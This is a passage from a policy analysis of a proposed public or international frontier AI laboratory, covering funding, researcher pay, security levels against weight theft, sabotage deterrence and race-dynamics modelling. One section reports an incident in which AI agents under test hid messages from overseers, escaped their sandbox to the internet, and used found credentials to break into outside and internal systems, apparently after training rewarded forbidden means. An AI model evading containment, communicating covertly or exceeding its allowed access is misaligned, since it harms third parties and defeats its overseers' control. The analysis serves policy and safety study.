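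At its original price, the 2024 laboratory would use up 63 per cent of the fund. If it cost €300 billion, as two years of rapid growth would imply, the fund could not cover it. The fund also seems poorly suited to the project. The Commission wants to invest hundreds of millions of euros in each of many companies and, as a shareholder, would presumably hope for a return, but EFAI's laboratory will be a non-profit. A company such as Mistral would be a more natural recipient, and the EU would then own a minority stake in a private developer but have no laboratory of its own.

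The gigafactories show how the EU has so far divided such costs. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven projects, split equally between the EU and the participating countries. E&E News puts the whole programme at €30 billion, so private investors would have to provide about two-thirds. The public money comes in two phases, with the larger share in the second, when each project has to expand. This limits the loss if a project goes badly and lets the funder withhold money later. The Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027.

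Juijn and colleagues think European governments tend to spread money too thinly because each wants a share. They cite an alliance of 16 countries that tried to build language models with less than €100 million in total. A frontier laboratory would require most governments to help pay for chips in another country, and to agree to pay again when those chips became outdated.

Pataki and Reddel suggest that the laboratory could reinvest its income from commercial models or use it to reduce the burden on taxpayers, but it would earn that income only if customers chose its models over better-known ones. Juijn and colleagues describe AI as a winner-takes-most market in which slightly inferior products may find almost no users. They use this to argue against a small laboratory, but the same reasoning applies to a large one that buys a single generation of chips and then falls behind.

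### What could be resold?

If the laboratory failed, the governments that own it could rent out the data centres. Juijn and colleagues say this would recover most of the spending on infrastructure, because companies and academics are so short of compute. But the €6.4 billion spent on staff, energy and operations would be gone, and the chips would lose value quickly. Berg and Ho assume that AI hardware loses a quarter of its original value each year, which would leave the €18.6 billion of chips and networking worth about €4.6 billion after three years. Buildings and power equipment last much longer. If they kept 85 per cent of their value, they would add €5.6 billion. The total would be just over €10 billion, about a third of what the governments had spent. If they closed the laboratory after one year, they would have about €20 billion in equipment and buildings.

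They might do better in today's market. An Epoch AI analysis from May 2026 found that demand for the output of AI models was growing much faster than the capacity to run them, so companies could still use older chips. The governments' loss would depend on why the laboratory had failed. If it had fallen behind companies whose products were selling well, there would be plenty of demand for its chips. But if AI had turned out less profitable than investors hoped, the companies would be cutting back too, and many used chips would come onto the market at once.

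Private AI developers would probably pay the most to rent the laboratory's compute. Governments that built the laboratory to gain influence over those companies could therefore end up supplying them with compute, although they could still put safety conditions in the lease.

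## Could a public project hire the researchers?

The Centre for Future Generations' 2024 budget assumes that the laboratory's 3,000 staff would cost an average of €500,000 each a year. Few public bodies pay researchers even half that much. The leading companies pay their senior researchers considerably more than €500,000, mostly in shares.

### Public and private pay

The British government has stretched its pay rules to hire AI experts for its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests companies' models. AISI's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, a job advertisement from the summer of 2026, offers between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, £74,605 is ordinary salary and £70,395 is a "technical allowance", which takes the post outside the civil service's pay framework for digital specialists. An earlier advertisement, IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*,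 has a lower base salary and a larger allowance, but the same maximum.

Private companies pay partly in equity (shares or rights to shares). According to Pave (2026), a company that sells pay data, the median grant to a newly hired senior research scientist is worth $4.09 million. If the employee receives it in equal parts over four years, as is common, the grant adds about $1 million a year to their salary.

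| Post | Yearly salary | Equity per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national AI institute: research posts | £45,505–£58,482 | None |
| AISI: posts below senior leadership | £65,000–£145,000 | None |
| US civil service: top of the main pay scale | Just under $200,000 | None |
| Centre for Future Generations' laboratory: average cost of all staff | €500,000 | None |
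| Companies in Pave's data: median senior research scientist | Below $321,000 | About $1 million |

At $1.15 to the euro, €500,000 is $575,000, less than half of what the median senior research scientist would receive. Paying researchers as EU officials wouldn't match that either, since even a director-general, in the highest grade, has a basic salary well below €500,000.

The best-paid researchers earn far more than the median. Pave finds that at well-funded private companies around San Francisco, the top tenth of equity grants at the most senior levels start at $45–60 million, or $11–15 million a year over four years. In June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but Meta's technology chief disputed that description. Pave's data include many companies that don't build frontier models, so its medians may understate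 pay at those that do.

Nobody knows what the equity will be worth when employees can sell it. Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 to a possible $900 billion, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), so early employees' shares are worth far more than when they were granted. Someone who joins now receives shares at a much higher valuation. A cautious researcher might prefer a good public salary, especially if earlier shares have already made them rich.

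The public laboratory also wouldn't have to pay everyone the average. If 2,700 of its staff cost €250,000 each, €825 million a year would remain for the other 300, or €2.75 million each. That would be more than the median senior package and less than only the most extreme offers. The difficulty would be political, because governments would be paying hundreds of scientists several times as much as their ministers.

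### Ways around public pay scales

A government can own a laboratory without making its researchers civil servants. CERN, as an international organisation, sets its own salaries. In the United States, the Department of Energy hires companies and universities to run most of its national laboratories, and the scientists work for these contractors. Contractors can pay more than the civil service, but federal law generally limits how much of each employee's pay the government will reimburse. The limit is currently somewhat over $600,000, and agencies can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers.

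Petropoulos and colleagues favour an EU Joint Undertaking, which would need a special exemption to set its own pay because the staff of existing Joint Undertakings, including EuroHPC, fall under the EU's ordinary employment rules. The laboratory could avoid those rules for part of its work by funding teams at universities and companies, which would keep paying their own staff. But its in-house teams, who would do the most sensitive and expensive research, would still need competitive salaries.

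EFAI avoids this problem because its researchers would work for a company, which could set their pay. But the company would be a non-profit, so it would have no obvious substitute for shares that might multiply in value. Leicht's middle-power project, part of which its governments could later sell to private investors, could offer staff a stake from the beginning. Those staff would then have a financial incentive to release models sooner, which is one of the pressures a public project is supposed to remove.

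### What else attracts researchers

The Star reports that many AISI employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages to do what some call a government "tour of duty". Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads a team that attacks models to find weaknesses, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after attending Harvard. Ian Hogarth, the institute's co-founder and chair, sold his shares in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. If a public project had the same rule, some recruits would have to give up very valuable shares as well as a higher salary.

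The experience of the AI Security Institute (AISI) is encouraging, but only on a small scale. The Star puts its staff at roughly 100, while AISI reports more than 100 technical staff alone. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million, compared with $10 million for its American equivalent. The Centre for Future Generations' laboratory would need about thirty times as many people. The researchers most willing to accept less money for a public mission would presumably join first, and each further hire would cost more.

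AISI also gives its researchers access to several competing companies' models before release, which no single company can offer, along with plenty of compute and no pressure to make products. A parallel laboratory might not get the same access, because the companies would be handing unreleased models to a competitor.

Compute may matter nearly as much as pay. Juijn and colleagues say academics have moved to companies largely to test their ideas at a scale no university can afford. Their design would have 400,000 chips, or about 133 for each employee. EFAI may get to use roughly 11,400 chips, which would be 38 for each employee if it hired 300 people. In Israel, where several new laboratories are competing for researchers, Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* reports that candidates often choose employers based on the problems they would work on, their colleagues and the computing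 resources.

A well-known scientist can be worth a very high salary because other researchers will follow them to a laboratory. Juijn and colleagues think Geoffrey Irving at AISI and Paul Christiano at its American counterpart had this effect, and want the laboratory they propose to appoint a respected chief scientist early. They also want its researchers to work in one lively city. Europe trains 12 per cent of the best AI undergraduates, compared with 18 per cent for the United States. But only 71 per cent of AI researchers who attended graduate school in Europe still work there, and more than 13 per cent have left for the United States. A large laboratory might bring some of them back to Europe.

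Freedom to publish is harder to promise. AISI advertises opportunities to publish, but it shares much of its work only with certain agencies and companies. A laboratory that built frontier models would have more to keep secret. It could still let researchers publish safety methods, which would matter to scientists who hope to return to a university.

### What the open letter says about staff

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. A copy of the list made that day has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The next day, Nolan reported more than 1,200 (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*),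 and Willison (2026) later quoted a count of 1,324.

The letter is good evidence that many of the researchers a public project would want worry about the pace of their own work. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, commented that safety teams have to sprint to prevent new risks every few months and will eventually face problems that need more time. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody is willing to stop alone.

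The statement is poor evidence that its signatories would change employers. It asks only for the ability to slow down and, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, does not call for a pause. If governments built that ability, the signatories could get what they wanted without leaving their jobs. Signing was also fairly safe. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, and that OpenAI publicly supported the aim. Even so, 267 people withheld their names. Some signatories work in sales or recruitment and would not help build a model.

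Several of the 70 public comments are wary of state control. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he distrusts how any government might use such powerful technology. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines objected that many plans for a slowdown give too few people control of AI. Prakash Murugesan of Meta came closest to endorsing a public body. He wanted scientists, engineers and government leaders to decide on safeguards together, but didn't propose that they run a laboratory. The people who left companies for AISI are better evidence of what researchers will do than these comments are, because they gave something up to move.

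### Merging the companies

A parallel laboratory would have to recruit each researcher. A single project formed by merging the companies could start with their existing teams, but it would still have to retain them. Pave reports that 21.8 per cent of non-managerial AI staff left their employers over the past year, compared with 16.8 per cent of software engineers at the same companies. Equity gives researchers a reason to stay, but a merger could make it worthless. If 1,000 researchers each held $3 million in unvested shares, replacing those shares would cost $3 billion.

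Some researchers would leave because of the project's purpose. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI*. Anthropic had already refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. These employees might accept Brundage's civilian coalition but refuse to join the military project that Aschenbrenner predicts. As with the other letter, signing doesn't prove that they would resign. They would also have fewer other places to work if a single project controlled all frontier work, though those with enough money could stop working.

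### Foreign researchers and security clearance

A classified American project would exclude many of the people who now build frontier models, because the United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens. The research group MacroPolo, whose talent tracker Juijn and colleagues cite, found that 37 per cent of leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in the United States and 38 per cent in China. Many foreign graduates have since become Americans, so these figures don't measure citizenship, and they cover universities as well as companies. But if even a quarter of a merged project's researchers could not get clearance, it would lose a larger share of them at once than the companies in Pave's data lose in a year.

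A project could reduce the loss by classifying only some of its work. Foreign researchers could study reliability on smaller models while cleared colleagues handled the most capable ones. But the two groups would then find it harder to exchange ideas, and exchanging ideas is much of the reason for putting them in the same building.

Britain relies more on residence than on citizenship. AISI says it may be able to hire people of any nationality, but it asks for two levels of clearance for its biology post. The lower level normally requires five years' residence in Britain, and the higher typically requires about ten. In its earlier advertisement, AISI asked for only two years' residence for the lower level. A British researcher who has spent the past decade in California could have more trouble qualifying than a foreigner who has spent that decade in London. A new European project would need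 rules that many governments could accept, and each might hesitate to trust another's checks on people handling its secrets.

### Would the companies become less safe?

A public project would want many of the same people who now make private models safer. The letter's signatories include OpenAI's head of safety and Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment. If one of them left, the company would lose someone who knows its systems and can object before it releases a model. Outside the company, that person might know much less, since AISI researchers receive no information about how companies create the leading models.

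A safety researcher at a company may help only that company, as Brundage argues, while a public laboratory could share its methods with all companies. Whether this outweighs the company's loss depends on the researcher's job. Someone who develops general ways of inspecting models could be more useful in public work, but someone who decides whether a particular model has passed its tests is probably more useful at the company, unless it can replace them quickly.

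A parallel laboratory could limit the damage by recruiting from universities, training new researchers, borrowing company staff for a year or two, and approaching people who were already leaving. At the turnover rate Pave reports, a company with 200 safety researchers would lose about 44 a year. A merged project would not leave any of its member companies competing with fewer safety staff, but it could still assign safety researchers to making models more capable.

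### How many people will it need?

AI systems already do part of the research. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first and largest stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote beneath the open letter that models do more of the work every month, including designing experiments and analysing the results. His colleague Alex Cloud wrote his own code a year ago and now gives high-level instructions to Claude, Anthropic's model. Both work for a company that sells such models, but they described the change as a reason for concern. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues agree that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it is less clear how much this will speed up the development of new capabilities.

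If these tools let the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory work with half as many people, the same staff budget would pay an average of €1 million each. But the companies could also work with fewer people, and bid even more for the few researchers whose judgement they still needed. Replacing staff with AI researchers would also mean spending more on compute to run them. The public laboratory would probably have to rent these AI researchers from the companies, at least at first, and a company could keep its best research model for its own staff.

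## Would it protect models better against theft and sabotage?

The most obvious target for thieves is a laboratory's model weights. Anyone who copied them could use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Thieves would also want the laboratory's research methods, which could help them train better models of their own. A saboteur might disrupt training, for example by adding data that gives the model a hidden flaw or by disabling the data centre.

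Weights are easier to guard than methods because they are much larger. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes, and the only connection out of the building carries one megabyte a second. Copying the model would take 23 days, giving the guards a good chance of noticing. Sending a 20-page description of a new training method would take less than a tenth of a second, and a researcher could also remember it. Experts consulted for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) thought that attackers of every kind, from amateurs to states, could readily obtain methods through people. Staff may give them away in casual conversation or a conference talk. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means telling each researcher only what they need to know.

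### Five levels of security

Much of the debate uses a scale of five security levels (SLs) that RAND (2024) published in *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND's researchers interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. They listed 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could use each one.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
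|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Good passwords, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, background checks on investors |
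| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and thought a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The scale covers only the theft of weights, so a laboratory could score well and still have its methods stolen or be sabotaged.

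A non-profit task force has since begun to turn SL5 into a detailed standard that also covers methods and sabotage. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes the threat as an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. To withstand it, a developer would train and study its models on a network with no outside connections and keep the weights in an even more isolated part of that network, inside a single building. Only people who had passed the strictest of five levels of vetting could enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and even they would have to work in pairs.

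The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It is starting with buildings and hardware because developers cannot add them quickly later. A new public laboratory could plan for them from the beginning, but the existing designs for one do not. The Centre for Future Generations' 2024 budget is for Nvidia Blackwell chips, whose built-in protections fall short of SL5, according to Thiergart and colleagues. The Centre would also accept up to five computing sites. The draft standard would require large transfers of weights between sites to be made on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across all the sites.

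### How secure are the companies?

Companies do not publish their security levels, so outsiders estimate them. In *Security*, an undated talk, Lisa Thiergart put most companies between SL2 and SL3, with a few starting on SL4. She also said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, meaning they could probably resist criminals but not a determined state. It also mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023.

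The companies' own commitments have been modest too. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows their safety practices, reported that Anthropic did not claim its security standard for its more capable models would stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Google DeepMind planned for higher levels of security, but described them only as recommendations. Both may have improved since.

### What could a state add?

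A government knows more about the attackers than a company does. National security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states, so a company that prepares only for published methods will be unprepared for some of the worst attacks. An intelligence agency can also check job applicants against records that employers cannot see. Thiergart and colleagues consider their vetting scheme the strongest that private companies could feasibly run, but they are unsure whether it would be enough. A company's guards also could not handle some of the attacks on RAND's list, such as an armed break-in or a military takeover.

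This is partly why Brundage wants governments and companies to build secure data centres before they pool their research. He suggests that the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage for the United States, could regularly attack the project's defences to find weaknesses. He would also experiment with dividing the project's technical secrets so that a single defector could take only some of them. He admits that this might make it harder for outsiders to trust the project.

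A public laboratory might also find it easier to keep its models offline. A company has to connect its models to the internet to sell access to them, and RAND thought that bringing a model in public use up to SL5 would need further research. A laboratory that only did research could keep its weights on an isolated network. It would lose much of this advantage if it also ran models for hospitals, or gave people around the world remote access, as Brundage wants.

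Governments could offer companies much of the same help without owning them. Thiergart and colleagues mention classified contracts, shared intelligence and new legal powers as ways to improve vetting. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) recommend in *AI Security Priorities* that governments share classified warnings with AI companies and help pay for protection that is not worth its cost to any one company. Three of the paper's contributors work for a firm that sells security services to AI developers and disclose that it could profit from the recommendations.

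Ownership would matter most if a company refused the help or found it too burdensome. Strict security slows research because staff cannot talk, travel or run new software freely. A government could order its own laboratory to accept those delays.

### One target or several?

If several companies have similar frontier models, a thief who wants one only needs to steal from the least secure company. This weakens critics' worry that a single project would put everything worth stealing in one place.

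Suppose five companies each have an independent 20 per cent chance of having their weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. If the companies merged into a better-protected project with a 10 per cent chance, theft would become much less likely, but it would do more harm because the thief would get the combined work of all five. A parallel laboratory with the same 10 per cent chance would add a sixth target without making the five companies any safer, raising the chance of at least one theft to about 71 per cent. A theft from the laboratory would matter less if its models were well behind the frontier.

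These figures are invented, and the case for merging depends on the merged project being more secure than the projects it replaces. Bringing in more governments could make that harder. Each might want its own scientists and officials on the staff, and a spy would only have to get past the weakest vetting. Some of RAND's experts thought that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, which would leave few places for each member of a large coalition. RAND also warns that a developer's weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services operate against organisations on its own soil. Members would therefore have to trust the host government as well as each other.

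CERN faces this problem less because it publishes its results. An AI project could keep its weights secret and publish its safety research, but a paper on why a model fails may also help readers build a better one. Brundage would let outside experts criticise the project's security plans. This seems sensible because they may find flaws the designers missed, but it doesn't settle which research methods are safe to publish.

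### How well have states kept secrets?

The Manhattan Project guarded its sites, censored mail and restricted what each worker knew, but Soviet intelligence still obtained its most important secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, arrived with the British scientific mission, and the Americans relied on Britain's assurances about him. He worked on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, and in 1945 he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, also passed on information. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American design, in August 1949, and Fuchs did not confess until January 1950.

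Fuchs's case supports the worry about multinational projects, but Hall and Greenglass were Americans whom the project itself had admitted. The secrecy worked better against Germany and Japan, which seem to have learned little of use. Stolen weights would save a thief more work than the stolen bomb design saved the Soviet Union, which still had to produce plutonium. A thief with the weights needs only enough chips to run the model.

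More recently, in 2017, the website WikiLeaks published a large collection of hacking tools that a software engineer at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had taken from the agency the year before. An internal review found that the agency hadn't noticed the loss until WikiLeaks announced it. RAND cites this breach and one at the NSA as evidence that even organisations that spend heavily on security can lose sensitive information. It also cites breaches at Google and Microsoft, so the list doesn't show that governments are worse than companies at protecting information. Such lists are also biased towards failure, because the public doesn't hear about the secrets that an agency has kept.

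Both cases suggest that a state project would have the most trouble with people it already trusted. Better vetting might have stopped Fuchs, who had been a communist in Germany. Vetting would be less reliable against someone who changed their mind after joining, so the SL5 draft also requires monitoring, limits on copying, and a second person in the room.

### Would rivals try to sabotage it?

Some attackers might want to stop a project rather than steal from it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that builds superintelligence could threaten its rivals' security if it controls the system, or endanger everyone if it loses control. Either prospect gives rivals a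 reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks. A state that expects this may decide not to try to build superintelligence.

The threat of sabotage deters a state only if its rivals can tell when a project has become dangerous. They can see a large data centre from a satellite, but not whether the researchers inside have found a much better training method, so they might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Sabotage may also delay a project only briefly if copies of its weights are kept elsewhere, and the victim may treat the attack as the start of a war.

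Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, respond to critics of MAIM by arguing that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. In their view, states would threaten sabotage whether or not anyone adopted MAIM as a policy, and the practical task is to find measures that make the threats less likely to end in conflict. This is a reasonable answer to people who think MAIM would create the danger, but it doesn't make dangerous projects any easier to recognise.

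Gekker and colleagues report that the experts they consulted ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the most important priority in AI security. But they caution that a government that publicly names its AI facilities as strategic targets could draw attention to their value and vulnerability. A national project announced as a race to superintelligence would carry this risk from the start. Building stronger defences might also tempt a rival to attack before they are finished.

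The risk depends heavily on the project's purpose. The military effort that Aschenbrenner predicts is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind, while a European research laboratory like EFAI would give China or the United States little reason to attack. Private ownership does not protect a model, since a rival could expect the American government to take over a company's model if it proved decisive. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the leaders of an American project to plan in advance for sabotage, military threats and stolen weights. She warns that a careless or poorly secured national project could harm national security more than leaving development with the companies would.

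### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were copies of OpenAI's models that carry out a task step by step. OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software, with fewer safeguards than it uses for its public products. It had meant to cut the agents off from the internet and, in general, from each other.

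OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents began leaving messages for each other in an internal service that supplied them with software, and found a way to reach the internet through it. Looking for answers to their test problems, they used login details they had found online to get into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, and no person had told them to do any of this.

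OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. During earlier training, software had sometimes rewarded agents for getting answers by forbidden means, which probably encouraged them to do it again. The test made things worse because none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 problems, and the agents rarely gave up, even on problems that seemed impossible. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the problems the agents discussed in their messages.

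OpenAI's staff also missed several warnings. One team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests, but the people leading the response did not know how the agents had been communicating. By July 8 the agents had set up a new message board.

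Outsiders have checked only part of this account. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings in May and June came before that period.

### Would public ownership have prevented it?

A state laboratory that followed the SL5 draft would have had no connection to the internet, so its agents probably could not have reached Hugging Face. They could still have attacked the laboratory's own systems. Thiergart and colleagues regard a misbehaving model as a kind of insider, but their first draft includes no measures specifically for one. A private company could also isolate its network, and OpenAI says it is now restricting internet access and separating its test systems more strictly.

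Public ownership would have done less to prevent mistakes in training, because government researchers using the same methods could have rewarded the same behaviour. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests, so the problem isn't confined to OpenAI. A public laboratory might have more time to look for such mistakes because it would not be competing for customers. But OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage, so a product deadline was probably not the direct cause.

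Secrecy could have made the warnings even easier to miss, because in a compartmentalised project the team that saw the messages in May might not have been allowed to describe them to the security staff who needed to know. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an emergency channel for technical staff, modelled on one that the US government set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, that channel cut the time urgent reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar channel might have helped the team in May. It would have done less on June 27, because the alarm did reach the staff on duty and they let the test continue.

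## Would it slow the race or speed it up?

Companies competing to release the best model first are under pressure to cut safety work, an effect researchers call race dynamics. Some advocates of a public project expect it to relieve this pressure by replacing several competitors with one. A public laboratory running alongside the private ones would instead add a competitor, and a national project might prompt China to speed up. The result depends largely on how close the competitors are and how badly they want to win.

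### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

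In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a competitor succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the team minds losing. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an *e* of 1 thinks a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster. They call *e* "enmity", but a company could have a high *e* simply because losing would ruin it.

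Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the follower by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ, and winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore hold back as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ,

which simplifies to

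*s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

The leader can maintain a level of safety of at most its lead divided by how much the follower minds losing. If the result is above 1, the leader can maintain complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.4 and a follower's aversion of 0.8, the leader can set its safety no higher than 0.5 without giving the follower a reason to overtake. If the leader tried for 0.7, the follower could win with safety just under 0.3. Winning would be worth about 0.3 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14. At 0.5, the follower gains nothing by overtaking.

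The table shows how a public project could change this.

| Situation | Lead over the rival that sets the limit | Rival's aversion to losing | Leader's highest safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two private teams | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Public entrant close behind, equally keen to win | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| Public entrant close behind, less keen to win | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
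| Merger that widens the lead | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% |

A capable public laboratory that wants to win as much as the companies do makes the race much more dangerous. If it cares less about winning (a lower *e*), it makes the race neither safer nor more dangerous. This second case extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues, who give every team the same *e*. A government could try to keep *e* low by not tying the laboratory's budget or its researchers' pay to beating the companies, but this would be hard if it had founded the laboratory to restore national prestige or win a market.

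In this model, a public laboratory far behind the leader has no effect. If it were 0.5 behind with an aversion of 0.8, the leader could choose a safety level of up to 0.625 and stay ahead of it, so the private follower would still limit the leader's safety to 0.5. A small European laboratory such as EFAI's would probably be in this position. Narrowly overtaking the companies would be worse, because a public laboratory that led by 0.1 would have to limit its own safety to 0.125 to stay ahead.

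A merger can help by widening the leader's lead, even if it makes no one more capable. Suppose the second team is 0.4 behind the leader and the third is 0.6 behind. If the top two merge, the combined project's nearest competitor is 0.6 behind instead of 0.4.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when the teams' capabilities are random. If every capability between 0 and 0.8 is equally likely and *e* is 0.8, their formula gives a 67 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 83 per cent with five, because the best two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams alone. They recommend encouraging teams to merge, and suggest reducing enmity by sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

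In their model, the risk would fall from 67 to 50 per cent if neither of the two teams knew anyone's capability, including its own, because neither could tell that it was in a close race. A public laboratory that announced its progress might therefore make competitors take more risks, although secrecy would make it harder for them to trust each other. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can even reduce the risk, because only weak teams then cut corners on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

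Some of the model's simplifications matter for public projects. It assumes that precautions always slow development, so a public laboratory cannot help by inventing a safety method that causes little delay. It treats capabilities as fixed, so the laboratory cannot weaken a company by hiring its researchers. It includes no regulator that could set a minimum level of safety. It also assumes that only the first AI can cause a disaster, but in reality every project adds some risk. If two projects each had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 19 per cent, even if neither project was rushing.

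*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues also assume a disaster would hurt every team equally. This may be wrong when a state competes with a company. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, while a government is responsible for the whole country, so the government might accept less risk for the same chance of winning.

### When a public project raced a company

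Public and private projects have raced each other before, to read the complete sequence of human DNA. The US government and partners abroad, including Britain's Wellcome Trust, began the Human Genome Project in 1990 and planned to finish it in 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, later named Celera, would sequence the genome in three years.

The public project sped up. Wellcome increased its funding within days, and that autumn the project's leaders moved the finishing date up to 2003 and promised a rough draft by 2001. A few months later they moved the draft up to the spring of 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project finished in April 2003, two years ahead of its original plan. Competition was one reason. Another was that much faster sequencing machines, which Celera's parent company made and sold to both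 sides, came onto the market at about the same time.

The public scientists produced a draft so quickly by postponing some of the slow work of closing gaps and correcting errors. Their draft had more than 150,000 gaps, while the finished version had fewer than 400. The postponement did little lasting harm because they could correct the sequence later. An AI developer that postpones safety tests can also correct a model it still controls, but it can't recall weights that other people have copied.

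The race had a better effect on access to data. The public scientists released new sequences within 24 hours, and Celera used them in its own assembly of the genome. Celera sold access to its data. Academics could consult it without charge but could not freely download or redistribute it, and companies had to negotiate a licence for commercial use.

The economist Heidi Williams later compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes whose sequences were already public. She estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 per cent. Differences in the genes' medical interest could distort this comparison, but she found similar results when she followed individual genes as their restrictions ended. Competition from Celera may also have brought the public data out sooner, so her estimate doesn't show that science would have been better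 off without the company.

Celera's restrictions on any one gene lasted about two years at most, because they ended once the public project had sequenced it too. The public project reduced Celera's control over the data, without owning or regulating the company, by giving away almost exactly what Celera was selling. A public AI laboratory could give away safety methods in the same way. To undercut the companies' main business, however, it would have to offer competitive AI systems, which would bring it into the kind of close race that is dangerous according to the model.

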